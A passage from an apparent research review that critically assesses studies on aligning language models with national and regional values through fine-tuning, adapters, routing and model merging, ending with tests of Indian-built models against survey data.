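Answers from local people avoid the problem of a model inventing a country's views, but what a model learns from them depends on what the people were asked to do. Native speakers' ratings in the CARE dataset mostly improved cultural knowledge. Ordinary preferences between replies may reveal little about people's values, even when the subject is controversial. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined PRISM participants' comments on 775 conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% of the comments gave agreement with the person's values as a reason for preferring a reply, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual quality.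 The true share influenced by values could be higher, because people may not always recognise or state a value that influenced them. But the share of comments citing values did not rise steadily as the values in the two replies differed more, which suggests that many preferences were about quality.

The language of the data may matter less than its content. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Jinnai in which training on English examples of Japanese moral norms worked better than training on Japanese-language examples of Western ones. A national team that translates a foreign preference dataset could therefore produce a fluent model that still has foreign priorities.

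### Do the gains carry over to new questions and advice?

A fine-tuned model may have learned a country's outlook or only its usual answers to a questionnaire. The tests in the table differ in how well they distinguish the two. *Aligned but Flattened* tested models on the same topics as the training data, but with new respondents. A model can do well on such a test by memorising the most common answer to each question.

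Czolgowski and Iyasele went further by leaving the tested question out of training. But the WVS has other questions on religion, such as how often people attend services, and a model trained on those could infer an answer about God without learning anything about family or politics. One question is also a narrow basis for judging whether values carry over, and they chose it partly because the three countries differ so much on it. Differences between neighbouring countries would be harder to learn.

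PLURAL's test is the most demanding of the four. Its dilemmas come from a different research programme, its nine dimensions differ from those of the training survey, and models answer in free text. The adapters improved on seven of the nine dimensions on average, including attitudes to hierarchy, competition and planning. They got worse on humane orientation, which concerns kindness and generosity, and changed little on equality between men and women. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that safety training may make the model less likely to give answers that treat the sexes unequally.

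This seems to contradict Project Tapestry's result, in which new pretraining data hardly affected open-ended behaviour. The form of the training examples could explain the difference. PLURAL's examples present a personal problem and recommend a course of action, and its test requires the model to make the same kind of recommendation. If that is the reason, a team that wants better advice for the daughter should train on advice about families like hers rather than on ratings of how important family is.

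It is less certain how much of PLURAL's gain is specific to each country. The five adapted models kept less than a fifth of the variation between the countries. Suppose an unadapted model scores 3.0 on one dimension, while the published scores are 5.0 for India and 4.6 for Japan. If training moves both countries' adapters to 3.5, the error falls by 25% for India and 31% for Japan, even though the two adapters have the same score. Comparing the Indian adapter with Japan's published scores, and the Japanese adapter with India's, would show how much of the improvement comes from a shared move away from the starting model.

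In a separate comparison for India, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the survey answers with invented personas and kept the amount of data and the writing process the same. Training on the invented personas reduced the error by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the survey-based data. The survey answers therefore helped considerably, but training without them still achieved more than a third of the reduction.

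The comparison with prompting also favours fine-tuning more than it should. The country prompt was "The user is from India" or the equivalent. In other experiments, this wording had little effect, and asking a model to predict local answers worked better. A second prompt gave the model the country's published scores on all nine dimensions, but it often did no better than no prompt. Small models may be poor at turning a list of numbers into advice, so prompting a larger model with a description in ordinary words might close some of the gap with fine-tuning.

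In a blind comparison, evaluators from each country chose the adapted model's reply as more typical of their country's values 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan, and 58% in Brazil. The Brazilian result could be due to chance. The team used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so users would notice less difference in everyday conversation. The comparison also didn't measure which advice evaluators would want.

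### How matching a country can flatten it

Many alignment scores reward a model for ignoring minorities. Suppose opinion on caring for an ageing parent again splits 60, 30 and 10. A researcher asks the model to answer as each person and counts how often it matches that person's answer. If nothing in the prompt reveals who holds which view, a model that always says "take her in" is right 60% of the time. A model that gives the three answers in the correct proportions represents the population better, but it is right only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time.

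*Aligned but Flattened* measured this loss in six models with 4 to 9 billion weights. The researchers trained each model on the answers of 20 respondents from each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, Bolivia, China and Russia, and tested it on 80 others per country. The prompts described each respondent's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. The researchers also trained a second version without the American and Australian data. They scored alignment and also diversity, which they defined as the average difference between a model's answers for people from different countries.

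| Measure | People | Models before fine-tuning | Models after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity between countries, out of 100 | 37.9 | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 |
| Answers matching the most common human choice | 50.0% | 38.5% to 41.6% | 45.8% to 57.7% |
| Different options used per question | 3.61 | 2.06 to 2.66 | 1.06 to 1.71 |

Every model became better aligned and much less diverse. Gemma 2 lost the most diversity. Without the American and Australian data, its alignment rose by only 2.2 points while its diversity fell by 17, and it gave almost the same answers for a Nigerian as for a New Zealander. The diversity score compares people from different countries, so it doesn't directly measure disagreement within a country. But a model that uses little more than one option per question can't represent much of that disagreement either.

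Alignment can also fall sharply for some groups even when the average rises. All the model families became worse at representing one kind of Nigerian respondent, and this group's alignment score fell from 51.5 to 37.6 in the Qwen series.

The fine-tuned models didn't always choose the majority's answer. On trust in people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the models answered "do not trust very much" every time. They would have scored higher by choosing "trust somewhat", because when more than half of a population picks one option on an ordered scale, that option always has the smallest average distance from everyone's answers. The paper's explanation, that the models made a safe middle choice close to most people's answers, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

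SFT does not require this collapse either, since it teaches a model to copy the proportions in its examples, and the researchers had made sure the examples were varied. One pass through a small dataset may have been too little training. The models' probabilities may also have been more varied than their answers.

The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning can use only a narrow part of the network. The researchers recorded which internal units were most active when a model answered the questions, before and after training. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the original units were still among the most active after training, and for most models there were less than half as many newly active units as original ones. This is consistent with compression but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't prove that compression caused the loss of diversity.

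*Aligned but Flattened* suggests distillation as a remedy but doesn't test it. In distillation, one model learns from the outputs of another, and researchers have tried it against a similar collapse in models that process images as well as text. For cultures, the aim would be to preserve what the original model knew about smaller groups. Among the fine-tuned models, those with higher alignment weren't significantly less diverse, so the two goals may not be in direct conflict. Developers could start by using both measures, not just alignment, to choose between training runs.

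### Why questionnaires predict concrete priorities poorly

Survey-based training assumes that a person's general values indicate what they would prioritize in a particular situation. Yao and colleagues built the Re3Culture dataset to test such assumptions. They recruited over 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, though the released tables show 924. They checked each person's ties to the culture, such as nationality, language and length of residence, and sought a range of ages, genders and regions (in Singapore, ethnic groups rather than regions).

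Participants first completed two established values questionnaires. They then chose realistic questions in which values conflict. For each question, they selected the values that mattered, ranked them, wrote a reply based on that ranking and listed inappropriate replies. They did this once for what their community would expect and once for what they personally believed. One Singaporean, asked whether a person should stay in the background, ranked modesty first when answering for the community but rewarding competence first when answering personally. The dataset contains 6,402 such annotations on about 4,200 questions.

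A language model filtered the candidate questions and kept those on which models gave different answers for different cultures. Participants then answered only questions they rated at least 4 out of 5 for importance, distinctiveness and realism. Because of this selection, the questions aren't a sample of everyday requests. Family was among the most popular subjects in all four places, so the daughter's problem is typical of what people chose.

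To compare the questionnaires with these answers, the team converted both to the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and self-direction. They then checked whether the questionnaire ranked pairs of values in the same order as the person did in a concrete situation. The orders matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A mismatch would occur if, for example, a woman rated independence above duty on the questionnaire but put her mother's safety first when her mother could no longer live alone.

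Priorities also changed with the topic. The table shows the average share of emphasis that participants gave to two values.

| Topic | Conformity | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Law, rights and social justice | 0.201 | 0.153 |
| Personal life choices | 0.115 | 0.361 |

A single national setting for self-direction would therefore be wrong for one topic or the other. Answers had the most similar priorities when they shared both a culture and a topic. Answers on different topics differed more, even within one culture, so training a model on a country's family advice may do little to make its legal advice reflect that country's values.

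The link is weak partly because of the method. People usually selected about three values, so each answer allowed only a few comparisons. GPT-5.4 had to assign every selected value to one of Schwartz's ten, and some assignments will have been doubtful. The list of values also varied by question, which would make priorities look more dependent on the topic than they are. Better measurement would probably raise the 53%, but it would have to rise a long way before a questionnaire could determine what a model should recommend.

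Training on final answers alone has a related problem, because people can give the same answer for different reasons. Two Singaporeans said neighbours shouldn't pressure residents to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. One prioritised informing people and using resources wisely, while the other prioritised freedom of choice. A model trained only on their answers couldn't learn this difference, which might lead them to disagree about a compulsory limit.

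Asking for the ranking keeps this information, although the order of the values adds less than which values are selected. A model used to check the replies classified 95.3% of them as consistent with the participant's values. When the team swapped the top two values without changing the reply, 84.5% were still classified as consistent, so most replies evidently fit more than one order.

### Country-specific fine-tunes compared with people

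Yao and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuned models could stand in for the people they had recruited. They trained 22 LoRA adapters on the same Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights, one for each available combination of country and dataset.

| Source | What the adapter learned to produce | Examples per country |
|---|---|---|
| WVS | The country's most common answer | 222 to 258 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | The country's most common answer | 271 to 891 |
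| CultureLLM | Answers to reworded survey questions | 980 to 1,000 |
| CulturePark | Opinions from role-played conversations | 626 to 719 |
| CAReDiO | Synthetic answers refined to be distinctive of the culture | 936 to 2,060 |
| CARE | Model answers that native speakers rated 8 to 10 | 1,053 for Japan, 1,293 for China |

The researchers compared these adapters with general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and a much larger Qwen, and with five models developed for Japan, South Korea or Southeast Asia. Each model answered by default, as a member of the culture, and as a person with a particular demographic profile. The researchers then compared the answers with the values of all participants from the relevant country.

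In all three groups of models, playing a member of the culture brought the models' questionnaire profiles closer to people's, but the profiles remained much further from the full sample than random subsets of the participants were. Neither building a model for the region nor fine-tuning on a country's data removed the gap. Better questionnaire results didn't guarantee better priorities in concrete situations. Role-playing helped the commercial models on the questionnaire based on Hofstede's dimensions, but it didn't consistently help when models ranked values for the situated questions.

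The simulated people were also less varied than the real ones. They were closer to adults aged 18 to 44 than to older people, and in Singapore they were closer to the Chinese, Indian and Malay participants than to smaller groups such as Eurasians. In nearly every country, they were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves believed. A model trained on simulated conversations could therefore learn what people think their community expects, including the duty to take in a parent, and miss how many people privately make other arrangements.

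The comparison somewhat favored the human subsets over the models, because each random subset contained between 20% and 80% of the people in the full sample and so was bound to resemble it. For a simple average, basic sampling theory implies that the smallest subsets would be about 18% closer to the full sample than a new group of the same size, and the largest about 67% closer. A newly recruited group would be a fairer standard for the models.

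Fine-tuning could also produce better adapters than these. Those for the WVS and GlobalOpinionQA were trained on only the most common answer to each question, so they couldn't learn how people in the country disagree. All 22 adapters were trained on about 2,000 examples or fewer, roughly a tenth of what PLURAL used per country. A stronger test would train an adapter on the situated answers in Re3Culture, keeping each participant's ranking, and test it on people and topics left out of training. For the daughter's question, the adapter would have to reproduce the range of priorities among people her age and her mother's age, as well as the answer most of them give.

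## Can a few regional layers cover many countries?

A national adapter needs data from its own country, and many countries have few survey respondents, writers or raters who can provide it. A regional layer would let neighbouring countries pool their data. But it has to improve answers for each country in the region, including those that contributed little data, without erasing the differences between them. Several systems come close to testing this, though mostly on survey answers or cultural knowledge.

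### Four ways to hold several cultures on one base

The simplest design is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every request. Developers train it on examples from every country at once, and the prompt names the country. In a second design, each culture has its own adapter and the provider switches between them. A third design adds a router, a small network that selects and weights the adapters for each request. A fourth leaves the large model unchanged and guides it with text generated by smaller models, each trained on texts from one community.

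Adapters are small. A rank-16 adapter adds 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, or about 0.8%. Five regional adapters would add 3.9%, and 20 national ones would add 15.6%. Storage is therefore a weak reason to prefer regional layers, and the case for them depends on whether pooling data across countries produces better answers.

### Does pooling cause interference?

In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model on one country's answers can worsen its answers for another, and they propose CultureManager, which keeps one adapter per culture. Their own results are less clear. They fine-tuned models on WVS data from one culture at a time and from five together, then tested them on cultural knowledge and on tasks such as detecting hate speech. The pooled models did better in nine of the 20 comparisons for individual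 cultures. Pooling mostly hurt when the training data were plain survey answers and mostly helped when the researchers had added reworded questions.

Sharing also did better in two other experiments. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) compared one adapter trained on value questions in Chinese, Indonesian and Sinhala with a separate adapter for each language. The shared adapter averaged 79.6% accuracy, and the separate ones averaged 77.0%. With the shared adapter, accuracy was 5.6 points higher in Sinhala and 2.8 points higher in Indonesian, but 0.3 points lower in Chinese.

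*CoCoA* (2026) trained adapters for ten language settings to prefer items that fit a sentence's cultural context. A single pooled adapter reduced bias about 91% as much as the ten separate ones. It did worse on sentences with no cultural cue, where a balanced score is 50: it scored 56.2, and the separate adapters scored 50.3. The paper attributes part of this gap to interference. Countries can evidently share a good deal of training, but these tests measure accuracy or the choice of items, so they don't show whether a pooled model preserves disagreements over what people owe their parents.

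### When conflicting values average out

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUMA*, give a mathematical argument for expecting trouble with such disagreements. Suppose people in two countries rate from 0 to 10 how strongly children should take in an ageing parent. One country averages 2 and the other 8, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. If a model must describe everyone with a single bell curve, the best fit has its centre at the overall average:

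μ = π<sub>1</sub>μ<sub>1</sub> + π<sub>2</sub>μ<sub>2</sub> = ½ × 2 + ½ × 8 = 5

Here π is each country's share of the data. The fitted curve also has to cover both groups, so its standard deviation rises from 1 to about 3.2. Hardly anyone holds the view at its centre. In this example, that is an answer of 5, which is about 45 times rarer than an answer of 2. Sun and colleagues call this mean collapse.

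The argument requires "cultural sparsity", meaning that differences between groups far exceed those within them. The squared distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, must be much greater than the number of dimensions. In the example, it is 36 for one dimension. But studies of people's values usually find that no more than about a fifth of the variation lies between countries. For two groups of equal size, that puts the averages at most about one standard deviation apart. The squared distance is then at most about 1, and the combined answers have a single peak in the middle, so 5 would be the most common answer. Mean collapse is therefore a danger only on the few questions that split countries sharply.

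A language model can also give half its probability to 2 and half to 8, which a single bell curve can't do. If the prompt names the country, the model can give a different answer for each country.

CuMA, the system that Sun and colleagues built in response, has eight adapters and a router. The router reads both the model's hidden state *h* and a numerical summary *e* of the user's profile, which includes country, age, religion and education. It scores every adapter, keeps the two with the highest scores, and converts those scores into weights *g*<sub>i</sub> that add up to 1:

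*s* = *W*<sub>r</sub>[*h*, *e*]

*h*′ = *W*<sub>0</sub>*h* + Σ *g*<sub>i</sub>*B*<sub>i</sub>*A*<sub>i</sub>*h*

Each training example changes only the adapters it activates, so conflicting examples can train different weights. The team trained and tested the system on 500,000 WVS answers from 65 countries. The model had to predict each answer from the person's profile. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. A lower distance means the model's probabilities are closer to people's answers.

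| Method | Share of weights trained | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt, no training | 0% | 37.1% | 0.311 |
| One shared adapter | 0.37% | 34.3% | 0.254 |
| All weights retrained | 100% | 45.3% | 0.221 |
| Several adapters, router without the profile summary (HydraLoRA) | 2.31% | 46.5% | 0.235 |
| CuMA | 4.15% | 50.5% | 0.187 |

The shared adapter was less accurate than a prompt alone, which suggests poor training more than conflict between cultures. CuMA also trained 11 times as many weights as the shared adapter. CuMA's lead of about five points over full retraining is better evidence, because the fully retrained model had far more weights to adjust and its prompts included the same profiles. In a separate test with Qwen3 8B, CuMA's accuracy fell from 50.6% to 47.1% without the profile summary, and from 50.6% to 48.1% when the router blended all eight adapters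 instead of only two.

Sun and colleagues treat the dense models' more evenly spread probabilities as a sign of mean collapse. But a model that accurately reflects a divided public should also spread its probabilities, so that measure is ambiguous. *Aligned but Flattened* found the opposite pattern in fine-tuned models, which chose little more than one option per question. The distance in the table is more informative because it compares the model's answers with people's.

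Eight adapters serving 65 countries is close to the idea of a few shared layers. The router also grouped countries much as the cultural map does, for instance into African-Islamic and Confucian clusters. However, the grouping isn't independent evidence of shared values. A language model wrote the profile summaries, and it would place Egypt near Jordan because people write about them in similar ways.

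The paper tested "unseen" cultures by holding out combinations of characteristics, such as a certain age, sex and education in a given country, while keeping other people from that country in the training data. Accuracy fell by only 2.1 points. Showing that data from neighbouring countries can substitute for a missing country's data would require leaving out everyone from that country.

### Regional models as advisers

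*Modular Pluralism* (2024) had earlier kept the components separate by making each one a small model. A provider doesn't need access to the large model's weights, so the method also works with commercial systems. The small models, all based on a version of Mistral with 7 billion weights, each comment on a request. The large model then combines the comments in one of three ways, following the three forms of pluralism. For Overton pluralism, it summarises all of them. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute. For distributional pluralism, it answers once per comment, and the system averages the resulting probabilities:

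*d* = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*d*<sub>i</sub>

The weights *w*<sub>i</sub> add up to 1 and can match the size of each community. Most of the experiments used six advisers trained on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media, mainly American. The researchers then trained one adviser per continent on descriptions of cultural norms and compared the answers with GlobalOpinionQA surveys. With Llama 2 13B, the continental advisers alone matched national answers slightly less well than the original six, with an average distance of 0.319 compared with 0.299. Using both sets reduced the distance to 0.277.

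A more direct test added a single regional adviser to the original six. The Asian adviser reduced the distance to Japan's and India's answers by an average of 5.2%, and the African adviser reduced the distance to Nigeria's and Kenya's by an average of 6.7%. Alignment with unrelated countries did not decline. One regional adviser can therefore help more than one country, but the gain is small, since 6.7% of a distance of about 0.3 is only 0.02.

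The large model's final responses also left out much of the advice, reflecting about half of the comments on average. If an adviser trained on southern European families recommended that the daughter take her mother in, the answer she reads might not mention it.

### Cultural Palette: from continents to countries

Yuan, Di and colleagues (2024) tested the regional idea most directly in *Cultural Palette*. They trained five continental models and combined them to answer for individual countries, without collecting data from those countries.

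They started with 7,805 questions that people had asked in the PRISM project. GPT-4o wrote one answer to each for Africa, America, Asia, Europe and Oceania, 39,025 in all. It then criticised the drafts using Hofstede's six dimensions of culture and revised them up to three times. To train the African model, they marked the African answer to each question as better than each of the other four, which gave 31,220 pairs. They built pairs the same way for the other continents, and trained each model with a method that combines supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation in a single step.

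The combined system answers a question in three stages:

1. All five continental models draft an answer for the named country.
2. A merged model reinterprets the drafts from that country's point of view.
3. The merged model gives a final answer and a probability for each option.

The merged model shares most of its weights with the base. For the feed-forward blocks, it takes a weighted average of the five continental versions. A gate sets how much each version counts by comparing the prompt with short descriptions of the continents, so it needs no training. In one published example, the question is whether New Zealanders consider freedom or equality more important. The African and Asian draft answers were equality, the American and Oceanian ones were freedom, and the European one was "don't know". The final answer was freedom, which 67% of the respondents also chose.

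Yuan and colleagues compared the system with several alternatives on GlobalOpinionQA questions from 18 countries. A score of 100 means a model's answer distribution is identical to the country's.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 63.8 | 61.2 |
| Instruction to reflect diverse values | 66.4 | 61.6 |
| One model trained on all five continents | 67.4 | unreliable |
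| The single best-suited community model | 72.9 | 69.3 |
| *Modular Pluralism* | 73.8 | 69.5 |
| Cultural Palette | 75.9 | 73.6 |
| Cultural Palette without the continental drafts | 71.9 | 66.8 |
| Cultural Palette without the merged model | 70.6 | 67.3 |

One figure is unreliable because the paper prints the same results for it, in all 18 countries, as for Llama with the diversity instruction. Cultural Palette had the best average with both models, though with each model another method did better in four countries. The most relevant comparison is with the single model trained on all five continents, which the merged Llama model beat by 4.5 points even without the drafts. This is some evidence for keeping regional components separate.

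But one continental component doesn't serve its countries equally. When the team removed the drafts from the Qwen version, Nigeria's score fell by 2 points and Zimbabwe's by 23. The continents also don't match the cultural zones that social scientists use very well. For example, Bolivia shares a component with the United States, and Russia with Thailand. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that other groupings could work better.

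### Does the evidence support the claim?

The synthetic data may exaggerate regional differences, because GPT-4o was instructed to stress what was unique to a continent and remove anything that resembled another continent. Yuan and colleagues present the well-separated results as an improvement on PRISM, whose questions and answers overlap heavily between continents, but real populations overlap too. Some of the separation is also superficial, since the published answers tend to open with phrases such as "In various African cultures".

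One of the paper's two tests measures the models' agreement with held-out answers by GPT-4o, which also wrote the training data. This test shows that the models learned to imitate GPT-4o's picture of each continent, but it gives little evidence about the people who live there.

The survey test uses real answers, but a model can score well on it by spreading its probability across the options. If a public splits 60, 30 and 10, as in the earlier example, a model that gave each option a third would score 92 by the published formula, or 72 if the researchers took a square root, as their term "distance" implies. Five drafts that disagree could therefore raise the score just by making the final model less certain. *Modular Pluralism* similarly found that base models came closer to national surveys than assistants did, partly because their probabilities were more spread out.

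Yuan and colleagues also report how well the models' probabilities correlate with survey answers. The correlation was 0.555 for Cultural Palette and −0.044 for the version of Modular Pluralism they tested. A model can't reach 0.555 by hedging, so Cultural Palette seems to predict something about what people choose. That version of Modular Pluralism had a main score of about 70 or more even though its answers had almost no relation to the public's, so a high main score proves little.

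The paper concludes that learning from continents beats learning from countries directly, but none of the methods in the table fine-tunes a model on data from the country being tested. It is also unclear whether the regional training supplies the national detail, because every prompt names the country and the base model already has some information about it. A drop in Kenya's score after swapping the African and European components would show that the region matters.

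### Transfer between Arab countries

Training on one country and testing on its neighbours avoids the problem of synthetic continents. Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, did this with about 3,200 statements from 13 Arab countries on subjects such as food, weddings and family. Each statement had one correct ending and two wrong ones. The researchers gave models 12 examples from one country, either in the prompt or through a variant of DPO, and tested them on the other countries.

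With examples in the prompt, Qwen 2.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 17.7 points. Comparison with examples from elsewhere weakens the case that this gain reflects strong regional transfer. The next table shows accuracy on the Arab questions. In the completion test, the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible endings instead of having it pick a letter.

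| Source of the 12 examples | Qwen, multiple choice | Qwen, completion | ALLaM, multiple choice | ALLaM, completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 32.9% | 69.9% | 36.4% |
| Arab countries, average | 69.3% | 35.8% | 55.0% | 39.9% |
| Aceh, Indonesia | 69.1% | 34.2% | 65.6% | 38.1% |
| Papua, Indonesia | 71.1% | 34.5% | 71.2% | 37.8% |
| United States | 68.7% | 35.0% | 65.6% | 38.7% |

American examples helped Qwen with Arab customs almost as much as Arab ones did, so Qwen probably learned from them how to handle the questions. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, scored much higher without examples and usually got worse with them. On the completion task, Arab examples beat the others by 0.7 to 2.1 points. This advantage is the part of the results most likely to reflect regional knowledge, and it disappeared when the team trained ALLaM on the examples instead of putting them in the prompt.

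Accuracy gains from another country's examples also had no consistent relation to the distance between the two capitals, and their average correlation with a measure of cultural similarity ranged from −0.27 to 0.33 across models and methods. Twelve examples are a weak test of a regional layer, and the experiment tested cultural knowledge, such as what guests eat at a wedding, rather than values. But it shows why studies of regional transfer need a comparison with examples from another region.

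### Adding layers by arithmetic

Developers can also combine fine-tunes without further training. *CultureMERT* (2025), which adapts a music model to different musical cultures, uses a method called task arithmetic. For each culture *i*, subtracting the weights of the original model from those of the adapted one leaves a task vector τ<sub>i</sub>. The merged model is

θ<sub>merged</sub> = θ<sub>base</sub> + Σ λ<sub>i</sub>τ<sub>i</sub>

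where each λ<sub>i</sub> sets the strength of one culture's contribution.

Task arithmetic could in principle match countries that an ordinary average can't, because it allows negative weights. In the earlier example of six countries in two regions, the regional layers would be trained toward 4.5 and 6.5 on the duty to take in a parent. An ordinary average of the two lies between those values, so it can't match the countries that average 4.0 and 7.0. A negative weight on the second layer makes 4.0 possible, since 1.25 × 4.5 − 0.25 × 6.5 = 4.0. This assumes that a model's answers change in proportion to its parameters, which is only roughly true at best.

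Merging has worked well for combining skills. *MERGE³* (2025) merged models fine-tuned for particular languages with an English mathematics model, and the merged models beat both originals by 10% to 20% on translated school mathematics. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) first fine-tuned a Thai model further to bring its internal representations closer to those of a reasoning model, then merged the two. Skills in Thai and mathematics complement each other, but a regional and a national layer may favor different answers to the same question.

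*One Domain, Many Tongues* (2026) addresses interference by training two adapters side by side, one for interpreting satellite and aerial images and one for languages. A penalty keeps their corrections in separate directions, which suits two unrelated jobs. But a national value adapter has to change some of the answers set by the regional one, so keeping the two fully separate would defeat its purpose.

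### One request through three layers

Suppose the daughter lives in the country that averages 7.0. The provider first has to know where she lives. She can tell it, or a national service can assume it. CultureManager prompts the model to infer the culture from the text, which is unreliable when countries share a language. CuMA needs a user profile, and many users may not want to give their age and religion to get advice.

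The model then adds a regional correction *R* and a national correction *N* to the output of the base:

*h*′ = *Wh* + *B*<sub>R</sub>*A*<sub>R</sub>*h* + *B*<sub>N</sub>*A*<sub>N</sub>*h*

If the base alone would give advice at about 4 on the scale, the regional adapter should raise it to 6.5 and the national one to 7.0. Developers must train the two in that order. If they trained each separately from the base, the regional adapter would learn a shift of 2.5 and the national one a shift of 3. Adding both would push the advice to about 9.5, well beyond what either population wants. Training in sequence prevents this double counting, but it ties the national adapter to one version of the regional adapter, so every country has to test its own again whenever the regional one is updated.

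| Steps combined | Tested on | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| A router and several adapters (Sun and colleagues) | Survey answers and preferences between replies | A country with no training data |
| Continental models and a named country (Yuan and colleagues) | Survey answers from 18 countries | An added national layer |
| One regional adviser and a large model (*Modular Pluralism*) | Survey answers from two countries per region | Personal advice for those countries |
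| Two adapters with different jobs (*One Domain, Many Tongues*) | Images and languages | Two layers of values |
| A regional value adapter, then a national one | None of these studies | The whole sequence |

A regional programme would use the design in the last row. The result would also depend on the method used for national training, since DPO tends to preserve an earlier preference that supervised fine-tuning would replace.

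## Do the regional and national models built so far carry local values?

Companies and public institutes have released many models for particular regions and countries, and their supporters often promise more than fluency in the local language. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who said that a country's own AI "codifies your culture". Published tests give little support to that promise. In India, the country with the most detailed evidence here, models built for local users showed no clear advantage over foreign ones in reflecting local values.

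### How developers build them

Developers can train a new base model or adapt a foreign one. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a public project of each kind in *Buy versus Build an LLM*. Their team includes people who led both projects.

A Swiss team took the first route and pretrained Apertus from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens, using only public web crawls. The version with 70 billion weights took about 6 million GPU-hours to train. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), credits a grant from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and thanks Lia Rumantscha, an organisation that promotes the Romansh language. The team defined good performance as staying close to the best open models on standard tests, doing well in neglected languages and respecting the rights of data owners, and did not include matching the values of Swiss people.

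AI Singapore began the same way with SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia. It trained the first version from scratch, partly because the licence of Meta's original Llama ruled out commercial use. By the second version, open models with better licences were available, so the team switched to continued pretraining. For the largest model of the third version, it trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on another 200 billion tokens, then on 12.3 million English and 4.5 million Southeast Asian example pairs. Almost three-quarters of the pairs were thus in English. This training took about 76,000 GPU-hours, roughly 1/80 of the figure for Apertus, though the two teams used partly different chips.

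Some of the local material didn't exist online, so the SEA-LION team interviewed people about farming, the lives of migrant workers and social norms. Partners in Thailand and Indonesia also helped build data and train models, which led to more localised variants. This comes close to adding national layers to a regional model, but Lu and colleagues present it as a successful example of participation and don't measure whether the variants express different values.

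### Two tests of Indian values

*Fluent but Foreign*, the expanded 2026 version of the study that introduced the differential score, tests six Indian models with 7 to 24 billion weights. It compares them with global models of similar size and with GPT-4o. At least four of the six are adaptations. Sarvam-M is based on a model by the French company Mistral, Airavata and Gajendra on Meta's Llama 2, and Aryabhatta on Google's Gemma.

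The researchers first placed the models on the cultural map. With ordinary prompts, all six Indian models were further from India than the United States is, so an average American would represent an average Indian better than any of them on these ten questions. Under some other prompts, Sarvam-M was closer to India than the United States is, but Mistral's own assistant was closer still. Telling the models to answer as an average person in India moved the global ones about 20% closer and the Indian ones only about 6%. The researchers suggest that regional training may have made the Indian models more rigid.

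The second test used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. The claim about the average American doesn't hold on these questions, because four of the six Indian models were closer to Indian answers than the American public was, at an average similarity of 0.48. The next table compares four Indian models with the global assistants from the same families. The last column gives the differential score, which is negative when a model leans towards the United States.

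| Global assistant → Indian model | Similarity to India | Similarity to the US | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | −0.10 → −0.11 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | −0.11 → +0.02 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | −0.04 → −0.01 |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | −0.04 → 0.00 |

All four Indian models were closer to Indian answers than their global relatives were, a result the paper doesn't emphasise. But they were also closer to American answers, and a model can end up closer to both by spreading its probability evenly over the options.

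One question is whether military rule would be a good way to govern. Indian answers are spread widely, with 30% saying very good, 23% somewhat good, 11% somewhat bad and 17% very bad, while 19% refused to answer. Among Americans, 63% said very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, so its similarity is about 0.2 to India and 0.6 to the United States (using base-2 logarithms). A model that gave all five options equal probability would score 0.86 for India and about 0.53 for the United States, and so would appear much closer to India. On the question about drinking alcohol, the same model would score 0.65 for India and 0.82 for the United States, and would appear closer to the United States. These accidental differences could easily cancel out over many questions.

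The neutral scores of Airavata and Gajendra may therefore come from confusion rather than balance. Sarvam-M is more informative because it did much better on questions of fact. On the normalised score, it leaned towards the United States by 22% of the maximum, more than Mistral's assistant did. Asking the Indian models questions in Hindi moved the normalised score towards India by an average of only 0.06.

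These comparisons can't isolate the effect of Indian training. The Indian developers often started from a base model, but the researchers compared the resulting models with assistants that the global companies had post-trained. They argue that this is fair because post-training adds no factual knowledge. That may be reasonable for questions about customs, but post-training can change values a great deal, so Sarvam-M could lean more or less American than the model it was built from.

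### Local customs

Two more tests were about practices. One had 46 multiple-choice questions about India and 20 about the United States, such as which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey. The other described 29 Indian situations and more than 40 American ones, and asked whether someone had behaved acceptably. The researchers gave the model either the country alone, the country and a relevant value, or the rule itself, for example that people avoid eating with the left hand.

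| Test | Mistral → Sarvam-M | Gemma → Aryabhatta | Llama 2 → Airavata | Llama 2 → Gajendra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about India | 81% → 79% | 50% → 53% | 57% → 52% | 57% → 45% |
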